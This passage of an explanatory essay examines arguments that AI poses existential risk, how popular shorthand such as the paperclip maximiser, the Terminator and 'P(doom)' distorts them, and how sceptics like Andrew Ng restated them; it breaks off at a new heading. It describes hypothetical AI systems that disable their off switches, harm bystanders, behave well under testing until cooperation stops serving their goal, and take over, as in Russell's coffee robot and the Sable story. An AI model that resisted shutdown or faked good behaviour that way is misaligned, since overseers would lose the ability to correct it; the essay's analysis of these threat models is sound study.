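# Caricatures of AI risk arguments and what AI researchers believe

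## What are the main arguments for AI risk, and when is a restatement a caricature?

To argue that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk is to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 radio address, saying that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still feel humbled. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they want. Since about 2008, computer scientists and philosophers have developed these concerns into arguments with stated premises.

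People often refer to the arguments in shorthand, such as the paperclip maximiser (an imagined AI that converts everything within reach into paperclips), the killer robots of film, or "P(doom)", one person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Critics also restate the arguments in order to reject them. AI researchers who dismiss the risk may therefore have rejected only a simplified version, or they may know the full argument and find it weak. Distinguishing these cases requires a statement of the full argument and a way to decide when a shorter version is no longer the same argument.

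### The core argument

No single text holds an agreed version. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out to list holes in the case and had to assemble it first, from conversations with people who worry about AI risk and from scattered reading. The version that most defenders would recognise runs roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and some of those systems will plan and act better than people do.
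2. It is hard to write down an objective that captures what people care about, and hard to make a system reliably adopt one.
3. Greater capability does not by itself bring better goals.
4. Systems with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.
5. A capable enough system that pursues those sub-goals may be able to stop people from correcting it.
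6. So people could permanently lose control of the future, although nobody intended it.

The most familiar of these premises is that it is hard to give an AI system the right objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Russell's 2020 lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* adds a modern example. Social media companies set their software to maximise clicks, expecting it to learn what users want. But the software can also get more clicks by changing users until their behaviour is easier to predict. Better software does this more effectively, so progress in AI makes the outcome worse. Even if developers could write a perfect objective, they would still have to get the system to adopt it. Researchers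 use the term "alignment problem" for the whole difficulty of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that we should not count on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out for itself what it ought to want. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, based this on what he named the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. On that definition the thesis could hold even if moral facts exist and would move any fully rational being, because a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Bostrom allows that a very simple mind could not hold very complex goals, and that people might deliberately build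 a superintelligence that values human welfare. The thesis removes one reason for assuming that AI systems will have good goals, without implying that they will have bad ones.

The claim about shared sub-goals goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (2008) listed tendencies that advanced systems would show unless someone explicitly counteracted them, including protecting themselves, guarding their goals against modification and acquiring resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like those people feel, whereas most people have reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it. He uses the term instrumental convergence instead, and carefully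 defines it to mean that certain sub-goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so *many* intelligent agents are *likely* to pursue them.

Restatements of Bostrom's case can easily leave out several details. His argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. Such an agent need not value its survival for its own sake, and one that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep gathering resources to recheck its count if the extra checking had no downside for it. Expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent with rivals of similar power, and Bostrom concedes that the strategic questions in that case are not well understood.

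Correction might fail partly because a system with the wrong goal may behave well for as long as cooperation serves that goal. Bostrom points out that its behaviour could change abruptly once cooperation stops serving the goal, so good behaviour during testing would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The other difficulty is the off switch itself, the subject of Russell's best-known example.

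### The robot that fetches coffee

The example shrinks the claims about sub-goals and correction to four lines. In the 2020 lecture Russell sets them out as the robot's own reasoning. In the third person, with what each line requires, they are:

1. *The robot must fetch the coffee.* A person supplied this goal and it is the only one. It contains nothing about survival.
2. *The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.* This is a fact about cause and effect. To use it, the robot needs a good enough model of the world to connect its own shutdown with the missing coffee.
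3. *Therefore the robot must disable its off switch.* The step requires that somebody might press the switch, that the robot is able to disable it, and that nothing in the goal counts against doing so.
4. *And it should Taser the other customers in Starbucks.* Here the same inference covers anyone who might get in the way. Russell plays the line for laughs, but a goal that mentions only coffee gives the customers no weight.

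Russell gave a version without the story in a 2019 Facebook argument among AI researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent choosing actions for reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for everything else. A "human" has some probability *p* of switching the agent off before the coffee arrives, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore optimal however small *p* is, with, as Russell put it, "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious.

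The toy model assumes that pressing carries no risk of its own. If pressing carried a probability *c* of losing the coffee, say because other people would retaliate, it would be worthwhile only when *c* was smaller than *p*. The Alignment Forum glossary entry *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* says the slogan holds by default, if nobody has taken other measures, and if the agent understands its situation well enough. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, complained that both sides in the Facebook argument missed the real question of how likely it is that seeking power turns out to be optimal.

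Three years before the Facebook argument, Russell's own group had changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot whose aim is to maximise a human's utility but which is unsure what that utility is. The robot has a plan worth *U* to the human, and *U* may be negative. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch. A rational human lets good plans proceed and stops bad ones, so waiting is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

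Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

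If the robot is instead certain that the plan is worth 10, and the human wrongly stops good plans one time in twenty, then waiting is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so the robot again has a reason to bypass the human. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The coffee robot resists, then, because it is designed to treat a fixed objective as certainly correct. Russell calls this design the standard model of AI and proposes replacing it.

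### Self-improvement, and risks that need no rogue AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Omohundro included self-improvement among the basic drives, and Bostrom argues that many agents would have reason to improve their own thinking because better thinking helps with almost any goal. He adds that an agent might not do so if it has reliable advisers or if gaining extra intelligence takes a lot of resources. The incentive is strongest for an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

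The process does not require such an agent, since a company can assign its AI systems to AI research. Either way, it matters to the core argument because it leaves people less time to notice and fix a wrong objective. Someone who expects slow progress can accept all the premises above and conclude that there is more time to act on them.

Other arguments don't depend on an AI disobeying people. The most complete short list is *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts published in August 2024. It sets out each argument as numbered premises, alongside selected objections.

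| Argument | How it runs | One of the objections listed |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build capable AI agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, and the agents gain control | Competence may not beat every other form of power |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior cognition and coordination, and AI will surpass humans | Human dominance may rest on culture and stored knowledge |
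| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions, so people hand most decisions over | People already use far superior software without losing power |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for human choice to count | AI may speed up human participation too |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people bring about a future that most others would call catastrophic | The same is true of anything that empowers people |
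| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies and widens access to them | Developing a technology does not make its use highly likely |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their systems, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm | The harm may fall well short of threatening humanity |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves every party worse off | AI could push competition in either direction |
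| Large impacts | Very large changes generally bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts as well |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed experts give the risk substantial probability | They have no demonstrated skill at such long-range forecasts |

Grace and Young warn that the ten arguments are lines of reasoning that often concern the same scenario, so readers should not count them as ten separate dangers. Only the argument from competent non-aligned agents includes the premise that AI systems will pursue their own goals. Misuse falls under "catastrophic tools", where someone uses AI to develop something such as a weapon and the AI follows instructions.

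Concentration of power comes under "human non-alignment". The fuller wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who agree well enough on policy today. Given unlimited power, one might fill the world with pleasure-producing machines, another might return it to nature and the third might build magnificent churches. Each might regard the other futures as a radical loss. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised a nearer-term version in the Facebook debate. He argued that powerful people and companies already have interests at odds with the common good, and that AI could give more power to one person or organisation well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

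Gradual loss of control is the least dramatic of these routes. People could hand over decisions one at a time, each time because the AI decides better, and lose control without any battle over an off switch. AI Impacts compares their position with that of Henry VI of England, who was crowned as a child. A child monarch has official authority, but his advisers understand everything better than he does, so he finds it hard to act in his own interests.

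A critic who refutes the rogue robot argument has therefore not answered the arguments about misuse, concentrated power or gradual handover. Someone can also be deeply worried about one of these and think the coffee robot argument is nonsense.

### Straw men, weak men and reductio

Logicians distinguish several ways of misrepresenting an opposing case. In a straw man, the critic distorts an opponent's argument, refutes the distorted version, and treats the original as refuted. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified a form that needs no distortion. As *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) summarizes it, the critic selects a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition as a whole. Philosophers now call this a weak man. *Straw Man Arguments* (Aikin and Casey, 2022) adds the hollow man,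 in which the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to nobody in particular, usually with the words "some say".

AI risk arguments are easy to caricature in all of these ways. A critic could quote the "large impacts" argument word for word, reply that electricity had large impacts too, and dismiss AI risk entirely. Even though the quotation is accurate and the reply is fair, this would be a weak man because it leaves the coffee robot and child monarch arguments unanswered. "Some people think computers will wake up and hate us" is a hollow man unless the speaker can name someone who thinks so.

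Distortion is not always a fault. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) describe a music teacher who tells a pupil that her intonation "sounds like a tortured cat", which is false as a description but useful as a lesson. They argue that a straw man is fallacious when it is used to end a discussion too early and to make the opponent look unfit for one. By this standard, a lecturer who opens with the paperclip example to fix an idea in students' minds commits no fallacy, but a reviewer who uses it to show that the field is unserious probably does.

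A restatement can sound absurd and still be fair. A reductio tries to refute an argument by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion, and it is legitimate when the critic uses only premises that the other side accepts. Grace and Young's list includes a reductio of the premise that large impacts bring large risks. They observe that small actions also have large effects, as with the proverbial butterfly, and that "By this reasoning, perhaps we should never leave the house." This is fair because the absurdity follows from the premise as stated. Defenders can reply by narrowing the premise or by denying that the conclusion is absurd. Bostrom gives the second kind of reply about an AI that destroys humanity to calculate more digits of pi, which he thinks is possible even though it sounds ridiculous.

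### The test for a caricature

Since absurdity is no guide, the test has to look at premises. **A restatement is a caricature if it drops a premise that the argument needs, or adds a premise that the argument's defenders reject.**

An argument needs a premise if the conclusion no longer follows without it. A robot told to play chess instead of fetching coffee still has a reason to protect its off switch, so the argument doesn't depend on the coffee. But the off-switch game shows that this reason can disappear when the robot is uncertain about its objective, so the argument does need the premise that the robot is certain. Finding out what the argument's defenders reject requires reading their work. Aikin and Casey (2017) argue more generally in *Straw man* that a straw man works only on people who don't notice the misrepresentation, and that they can notice it only if they know the correct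 version.

Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if the goal is to play good chess, and a machine that is off plays no chess, then the machine should try to stay on. This is a good candidate for a fair simplification because it keeps the goal, the causal fact and the inference, and attributes no feelings to the machine. It omits the proviso about countermeasures, but Omohundro claims only that the machine has a reason to stay on, and that reason can exist even where designers have arranged for something to outweigh it. The sentence is a fair summary of the self-preservation sub-goal, but it would be a caricature if offered as the entire case for human extinction, because it doesn't explain why objectives go wrong or why people could not step in.

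Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the argument's logic, while some adults in lecture audiences have stood up, red-faced, and shouted objections. This is one speaker's recollection, but it suggests that some people reject the argument even when it is stated fairly.

In his 2016 Scientific American essay *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell describes "Hollywood's theory that spontaneously evil machine consciousness will drive armies of killer robots" and calls it "just silly". That theory is a caricature by both parts of the test. It adds consciousness and evil, which Russell, a leading defender of the argument, rejects, and it omits the premise about objectives. In the film version the machine turns on its makers, whereas Russell's robot does precisely what its maker asked. "Computers have no feelings, so they cannot want to harm us" is therefore a good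 answer to the film, but it doesn't work against the coffee robot, which never had feelings.

The test cannot detect a weak man, because an accurate quotation of a poor argument drops nothing and adds nothing. Detecting one requires checking whether a better argument has gone unanswered. The test also doesn't show whether the original argument is sound. It applies to supporters as much as to critics. In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) tells the audience that the one thing to remember is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A listener who remembers only that line has dropped the conditions that make it true.

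### How a steelman can mislead

The usual remedy for a straw man is a steelman, the strongest version of an argument that anyone can build, whether or not its defenders put it that way. Refuting the strongest version settles more than refuting a weak one. Aikin and Casey, who call the practice "iron manning", accept this but show how it can go wrong.

Their example is a 2012 television interview with the American politician Eric Cantor. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, pointed out that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes during a recession, and Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A sympathetic blogger then defended Cantor by attributing to him a more defensible claim he had not made, that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency. This made Stahl's accurate correction look like an attack on a straw man.

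The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a newspaper column warns that machines will become conscious and turn on humanity, and an engineer replies that this is fantasy. A defender of AI risk could then cite the off-switch game and accuse the engineer of dodging the real argument, even though the engineer had answered what the columnist wrote. Steelmanning can also make sceptics' claims look better than they were. A charitable reader can turn "AI is only a tool" into a worked-out position about systems that never pursue goals of their own, which the person who said it may never have considered.

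A steelman can seriously mislead anyone trying to learn what researchers believe, because it may be an argument that nobody holds. Testing whether it succeeds or fails helps assess the risk, but it isn't evidence of why a particular scientist is worried or unworried. That evidence has to come from what the scientist said, including the parts that are badly put.

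## How did the paperclip maximiser and the Terminator come to stand for these arguments?

The paperclip maximiser has changed a good deal as people have repeated it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the example's two possible inventors, defines it formally in *Paperclip maximizer*, on the forum LessWrong. In this definition, the agent always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it values each paperclip in proportion to how long the paperclip lasts. The definition leaves open where the agent got this goal. Writers since 2003 have explained the goal's origin in different ways, and their explanations determine which premises of the argument remain.

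### Paperclips before the factory

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He mentioned in passing an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, but did not explain how anyone would come to build one. That summer, Bostrom used the same example in a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden. He may well have written the paper before March, so it is unclear who used the example first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message of his that used it, but apparently no one did.

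In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) first mentions paperclips in a list of ways in which machine minds might differ from human ones. A superintelligence's only goal might be to serve humanity, or it might be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine might resist every attempt to change it. Bostrom later describes how a superintelligence could end up with the paperclip goal. A well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities.

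This version has no factory owner and no request for paperclips. In a few sentences, which Bostrom calls a "cartoonish sketch", it illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective, and the machine's resistance to correction. Nearly every retelling omits the paper's conclusion. Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could help with other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

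### The factory arrives

The factory comes from chapter 8 of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Somebody gives an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" the final goal of maximising paperclip output, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom was illustrating what he called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns everything within reach into means to its end, so it hardly matters how the AI got its goal. He used a separate example for badly worded goals, in which an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

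The 2014 version kept the premise about acquiring resources but dropped the programmers' mistake. It also added a person who wants paperclips and says so. Readers can easily miss that the chapter also assumes the AI has already gained a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists another of Bostrom's illustrations of the same point, a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", but the mathematical version never caught on the way the paperclips did.

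Reviewers and journalists simplified the argument further within weeks. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) kept it general by quoting Bostrom saying that the goal "could be anything", but described people giving the AI its goal explicitly. The following month, a review on Fourmilab, the website of the programmer John Walker, expanded the factory story. Walker acknowledged difficult questions about a superintelligence's motivations, but asked readers to ignore them and assume that people can specify a goal to which the machine stays faithful. In his story, a factory's management software becomes the first superintelligence, and the universe ends up as paperclips because the factory manager "didn't hire a philosopher". Most people who retold the story didn't mention that it left out these questions, and may not have known that it did.

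Another addition to the story made the machine sound stupid. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the danger as a powerful agent that "lacks common sense", and sums up the story as a harmless goal followed by bad programming and the end of the human race. In The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, the AI takes its task literally. These versions invite the objection that a machine that maximises paperclips can hardly count as intelligent, let alone superintelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes this objection to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and others. But Bostrom's machine could know perfectly well what its makers wanted and have no reason to do it.

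The game *Universal Paperclips*, which the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017, made the example familiar to people who had never heard of Bostrom. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* describes how the player has to make as many paperclips as possible, and begins by selling them and buying upgrades until the business mostly runs itself. The player turns out to be the AI. Humans give it more computing power as it earns their "trust", for example by curing cancer. Then it releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, takes over the Earth, and sends probes into space to make more paperclips.

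The game represents the argument better than many articles did. It includes the AI's acquisition of resources and the point that an AI may behave well only until it no longer needs to. Some of the probes even drift from their original goal, and the player has to fight them. But the player starts with the goal of making paperclips, so the game leaves out designers who tried to give the machine a different goal. The setting is a business, as in the book, and Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* traced the game to Bostrom's 2014 passage.

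By 2018 the example was common enough for the economist Joshua Gans to write about it for other economists. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), he remarked on the surprising amount of attention that a "paperclip apocalypse" had received, and described its starting point as a trivial or innocuous intention. The factory has since appeared in accounts of the original paper. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom in a 2025 book, describes him imagining a system "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory" and then continues with his words from 2003, although his paper that year included no such task.

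Different retellings of the example left out different details. In The Economist's 2016 version, reprinted in Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, an AI simply "decides" to amass paperclips. Bostrom also kept using the older form. NZ Herald reported that he told an audience in Santa Fe about a superintelligence "whose only goal" is paperclips, with no mention of a factory. Still, Miles Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, had already complained in his 2015 review *Taking superintelligence seriously* that the media often mischaracterised Bostrom's ideas.

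### Was the original point a different one?

Yudkowsky thinks people draw the wrong lesson from the popular version. In posts on Twitter in 2018 and 2022, he explained that the builders in his example were never trying to make paperclips. They wanted something useful, lost control of what the system came to value, and ended up with a system whose goal looks random from the outside. A tiny molecule shaped like a paperclip happens to satisfy that goal using the fewest resources. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* now uses "squiggle" instead of "paperclip" so that readers don't picture office supplies.

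The two lessons are easy to tell apart when people replace the machines. In *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on LessWrong, John asks Mary for ten paperclips. If he gets a disaster because he asked for the wrong thing, researchers call it a failure of outer alignment, which better instructions would fix. If Mary ignores him and makes mountains of paperclips because she likes them, even when he asks for money and a holiday instead, it is a failure of inner alignment, and better instructions would not help.

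Yudkowsky is right that the early texts contain no factory and no foolish order, but they give weaker support to his claim about what the example originally meant. The best evidence for that claim is his message to the SL4 mailing list, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, December 2004). A correspondent wanted a way to tell investors what AI was likely to do for them. Yudkowsky answered that it was likely to "turn the solar system into paperclips", and that doing something *for us* "takes a little more work". In this exchange, paperclips are the default outcome for developers who want profits.

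Ten months earlier, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (Yudkowsky, February 2004), he had instead written as though the builder picks the goal, remarking that anyone who wants something other than paperclips should not build a "paperclip optimization process". The remark was an aside in a discussion of how distant copies of a mind could coordinate, so it is weak evidence of his view. But neither message describes a system that acquires the wrong goal during training, and the message of March 2003 gives no origin for the goal. The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment date only from 2019.

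Yudkowsky did make the point about training early on, with a different example. Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to value human happiness by training them to recognise it in people's faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill space with "tiny molecular smiley faces", because these could satisfy whatever it had learned. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) quotes Yudkowsky insisting that the problem is general to supervised learning and reinforcement, but denies that Yudkowsky had demonstrated this. So Yudkowsky held the view he now attaches to the paperclip by 2006 at the latest, though it is unproven whether he meant it by "paperclips" in 2003. He has also blamed the popular press for the paperclip factory, unfairly, since Bostrom's book had one.

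The dispute matters because the two versions need different solutions. Not telling the AI to maximise paperclips is a sensible response to the factory version. It doesn't help with a system that fails to adopt the goal its makers intended, and modern AI systems get their dispositions from training rather than from a line of code that states a goal.

### The Terminator

The paperclip maximiser is at least a better illustration than the film robots, because its goal can't be mistaken for a human grudge. Defenders of the argument tried from the start to distance it from those films. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) included a section on movie clichés about AI. In a 2007 essay on reasoning from fictional evidence, he complained that more than half the time when he raised the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac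 Asimov's robots.

In James Cameron's 1984 film, a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and decides to exterminate humanity. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators panicked and tried to shut it down, and that Skynet started a nuclear war in response. The films therefore share one element with the risk arguments, a machine that defends itself against being switched off. They add the evil machine consciousness that Russell dismissed as silly and a long war that people can fight with guns. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead expect that a superintelligence hostile to human interests would win before most people noticed a conflict.

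Journalists used the Terminator image because readers already knew it. When Cambridge academics announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, British newspapers called it a "Terminator centre". Salon's 2014 interview with Bostrom introduced his subject as the leap "from Siri to Skynet". People who were worried about AI used the image too. Elon Musk, explaining his interest in AI companies on CNBC in June 2014, said there had been movies about this, like *Terminator*. An audience that hears the comparison quickly understands that somebody fears losing control of machines, but also gets the impression that the fear comes from a film.

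### P(doom)

The third shorthand, "P(doom)", has no story in it. It borrows the notation for probability, and it circulated for years on LessWrong and in related communities, half as a joke, before newspapers took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A P(doom) of 10% is a conclusion without any premises, so it cannot misstate the argument. But people asked for their P(doom) are often answering different questions.

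Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave three estimates in *My views on "doom"*, a post from April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. Any of these could be his P(doom), depending on which outcome counts as doom, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. He added that his figures shift from day to day and that readers should not take the digits seriously.

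Published lists of probability estimates for AI catastrophe usually omit the definitions of the events being estimated. Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, for example, gave overlapping ranges for different events. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2023 podcast interview that there was a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and he included misuse and conflict between nations. Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years.

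A person who gives a number does commit to something. "I'm concerned about AI" could mean almost anything, but a researcher who says 1% clearly disagrees with one who says 90%, even if neither has defined "doom" very well. The numbers don't show what they disagree about.

### How defenders shorten their own case

Defenders of these arguments, like critics and journalists, have often compressed them, and have done so on purpose. An exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that they do this because a careful list of premises can confuse an intelligent reader from the first line, while the paperclip example usually doesn't. Yudkowsky sent Caplan a numbered list of premises, which Caplan published with replies on Econlib (2016). The first item combined the orthogonality thesis and several related claims in one sentence. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice"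 but said that the rest had too much jargon for him to know whether he agreed. The second item explained instrumental convergence with a paperclip maximiser that "doesn't hate you" but can use your atoms.

Shortening an argument can also make it look stronger than it is. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that certain outcomes were possible, then informally presented those arguments as if they showed the outcomes were likely. A vivid example makes it easier to confuse the two, because listeners remember the outcome and forget that it was presented only as a possibility.

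The most successful short version of these arguments is the statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It states in 22 words that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. None of those three company heads had signed the much longer open letter that March, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message.

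Because the statement is so short, it was signed by people who would not have agreed on a paragraph. It doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction, so a signature reveals little about why the signatory is worried. A person could sign it because they fear rogue agents or because they fear terrorists with AI-designed viruses. The statement isn't a caricature, since it doesn't purport to give an argument. But a sceptical reader who wants an argument must look elsewhere, and the first one that comes to mind may be the plot of *The Terminator*.

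*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower claim than its title. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds an artificial *superintelligence* with anything like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. They don't think a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. The title leaves out conditions that the argument needs, so by the test for a caricature it is a poor summary of the book.

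Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies heavily on parables. In one, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis, birdlike aliens who care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests discuss whether other intelligent beings would care too. To explain the failure to instil a goal, the book uses evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like ice cream and invented contraception. This example makes the point Yudkowsky says the paperclip was meant to make, without a factory that might confuse readers. The middle of the book is a story about an AI named Sable that escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real events would differ, but a story needs specific steps, and a reader who finds one of them far-fetched may reject the argument too.

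### What happens to a warning as people pass it on

These histories show that the shorthand lost premises of the original arguments, but they don't explain why. Psychologists have studied something similar with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone. The most relevant experiment is *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), for which Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier set up 15 chains of ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then talked about it with the second person, who talked with the third, and so on.

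The messages became shorter and less accurate as they moved down the chains, and people at the ends of different chains had heard rather different things about triclosan. Impressions of how dangerous it was survived better than the facts. People shaped the message to fit what they already thought, which influenced the judgement of whoever heard it next. When Moussaïd and his colleagues simulated the process on a computer, small initial leanings grew more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

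If AI risk arguments behave in the same way, a mildly sceptical community should end up with a sillier version of the argument and dismiss it more firmly, while a mildly worried community should become more certain of doom. This is an inference, because the participants weren't experts, the subject was a chemical in soap, and nobody appears to have run such a chain with AI researchers or with an argument about AI. The participants also had to rely on what the previous person told them, whereas a researcher who hears about the paperclip maximiser can read Bostrom.

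Going back to the source may help less than one would hope. In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills had chains of eight people pass on written messages about several topics, including nuclear power, which people tend to dread. The messages about nuclear power grew more negative along the chain, and showing the sixth person the original, balanced information did not reverse this.

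## How have prominent researchers restated the arguments in order to reject them?

People who hear about AI risk at third hand may well reject a garbled version of the argument. The best-known sceptics are less likely to have done so, because they could read the original texts and some of them argued directly with the argument's defenders. Their public statements from 2015 to 2026 show what they took the argument to be and why they rejected it. The statements don't show how many colleagues already agreed or how many changed their minds, so they aren't evidence that the sceptics influenced other researchers.

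### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In the interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he saw no path for the software he worked on "to turn evil". He said he did not work on preventing that any more than he worked on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on the problem productively now.

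Ng's talk of evil is a caricature, since it adds a premise that the argument's defenders reject. He also brought in sentience and consciousness, which the coffee robot doesn't need. But in comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars, Ng granted that it could one day kill people and claimed only that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), defended him on this ground. A shorter version of the remark from a year later leaves out the point about productive work. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes Ng telling a conference that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

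Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people are already putting enormous resources into the journey. He wrote that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what anyone would breathe there. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adds in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections, that safety methods might take longer to develop than superintelligence.

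Ng's timescale looks much less plausible now than it did in 2015. He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas, because English-to-Chinese translation software had processed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people did. Eight years later, the physicist Max Tegmark cited GPT-4's English-to-Chinese translation as a sign of how far AI had come. Ng's doubt that safety work could be productive is harder to dismiss, because in 2015 researchers had to guess what superhuman systems would be like.

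### Pinker's gifted morons

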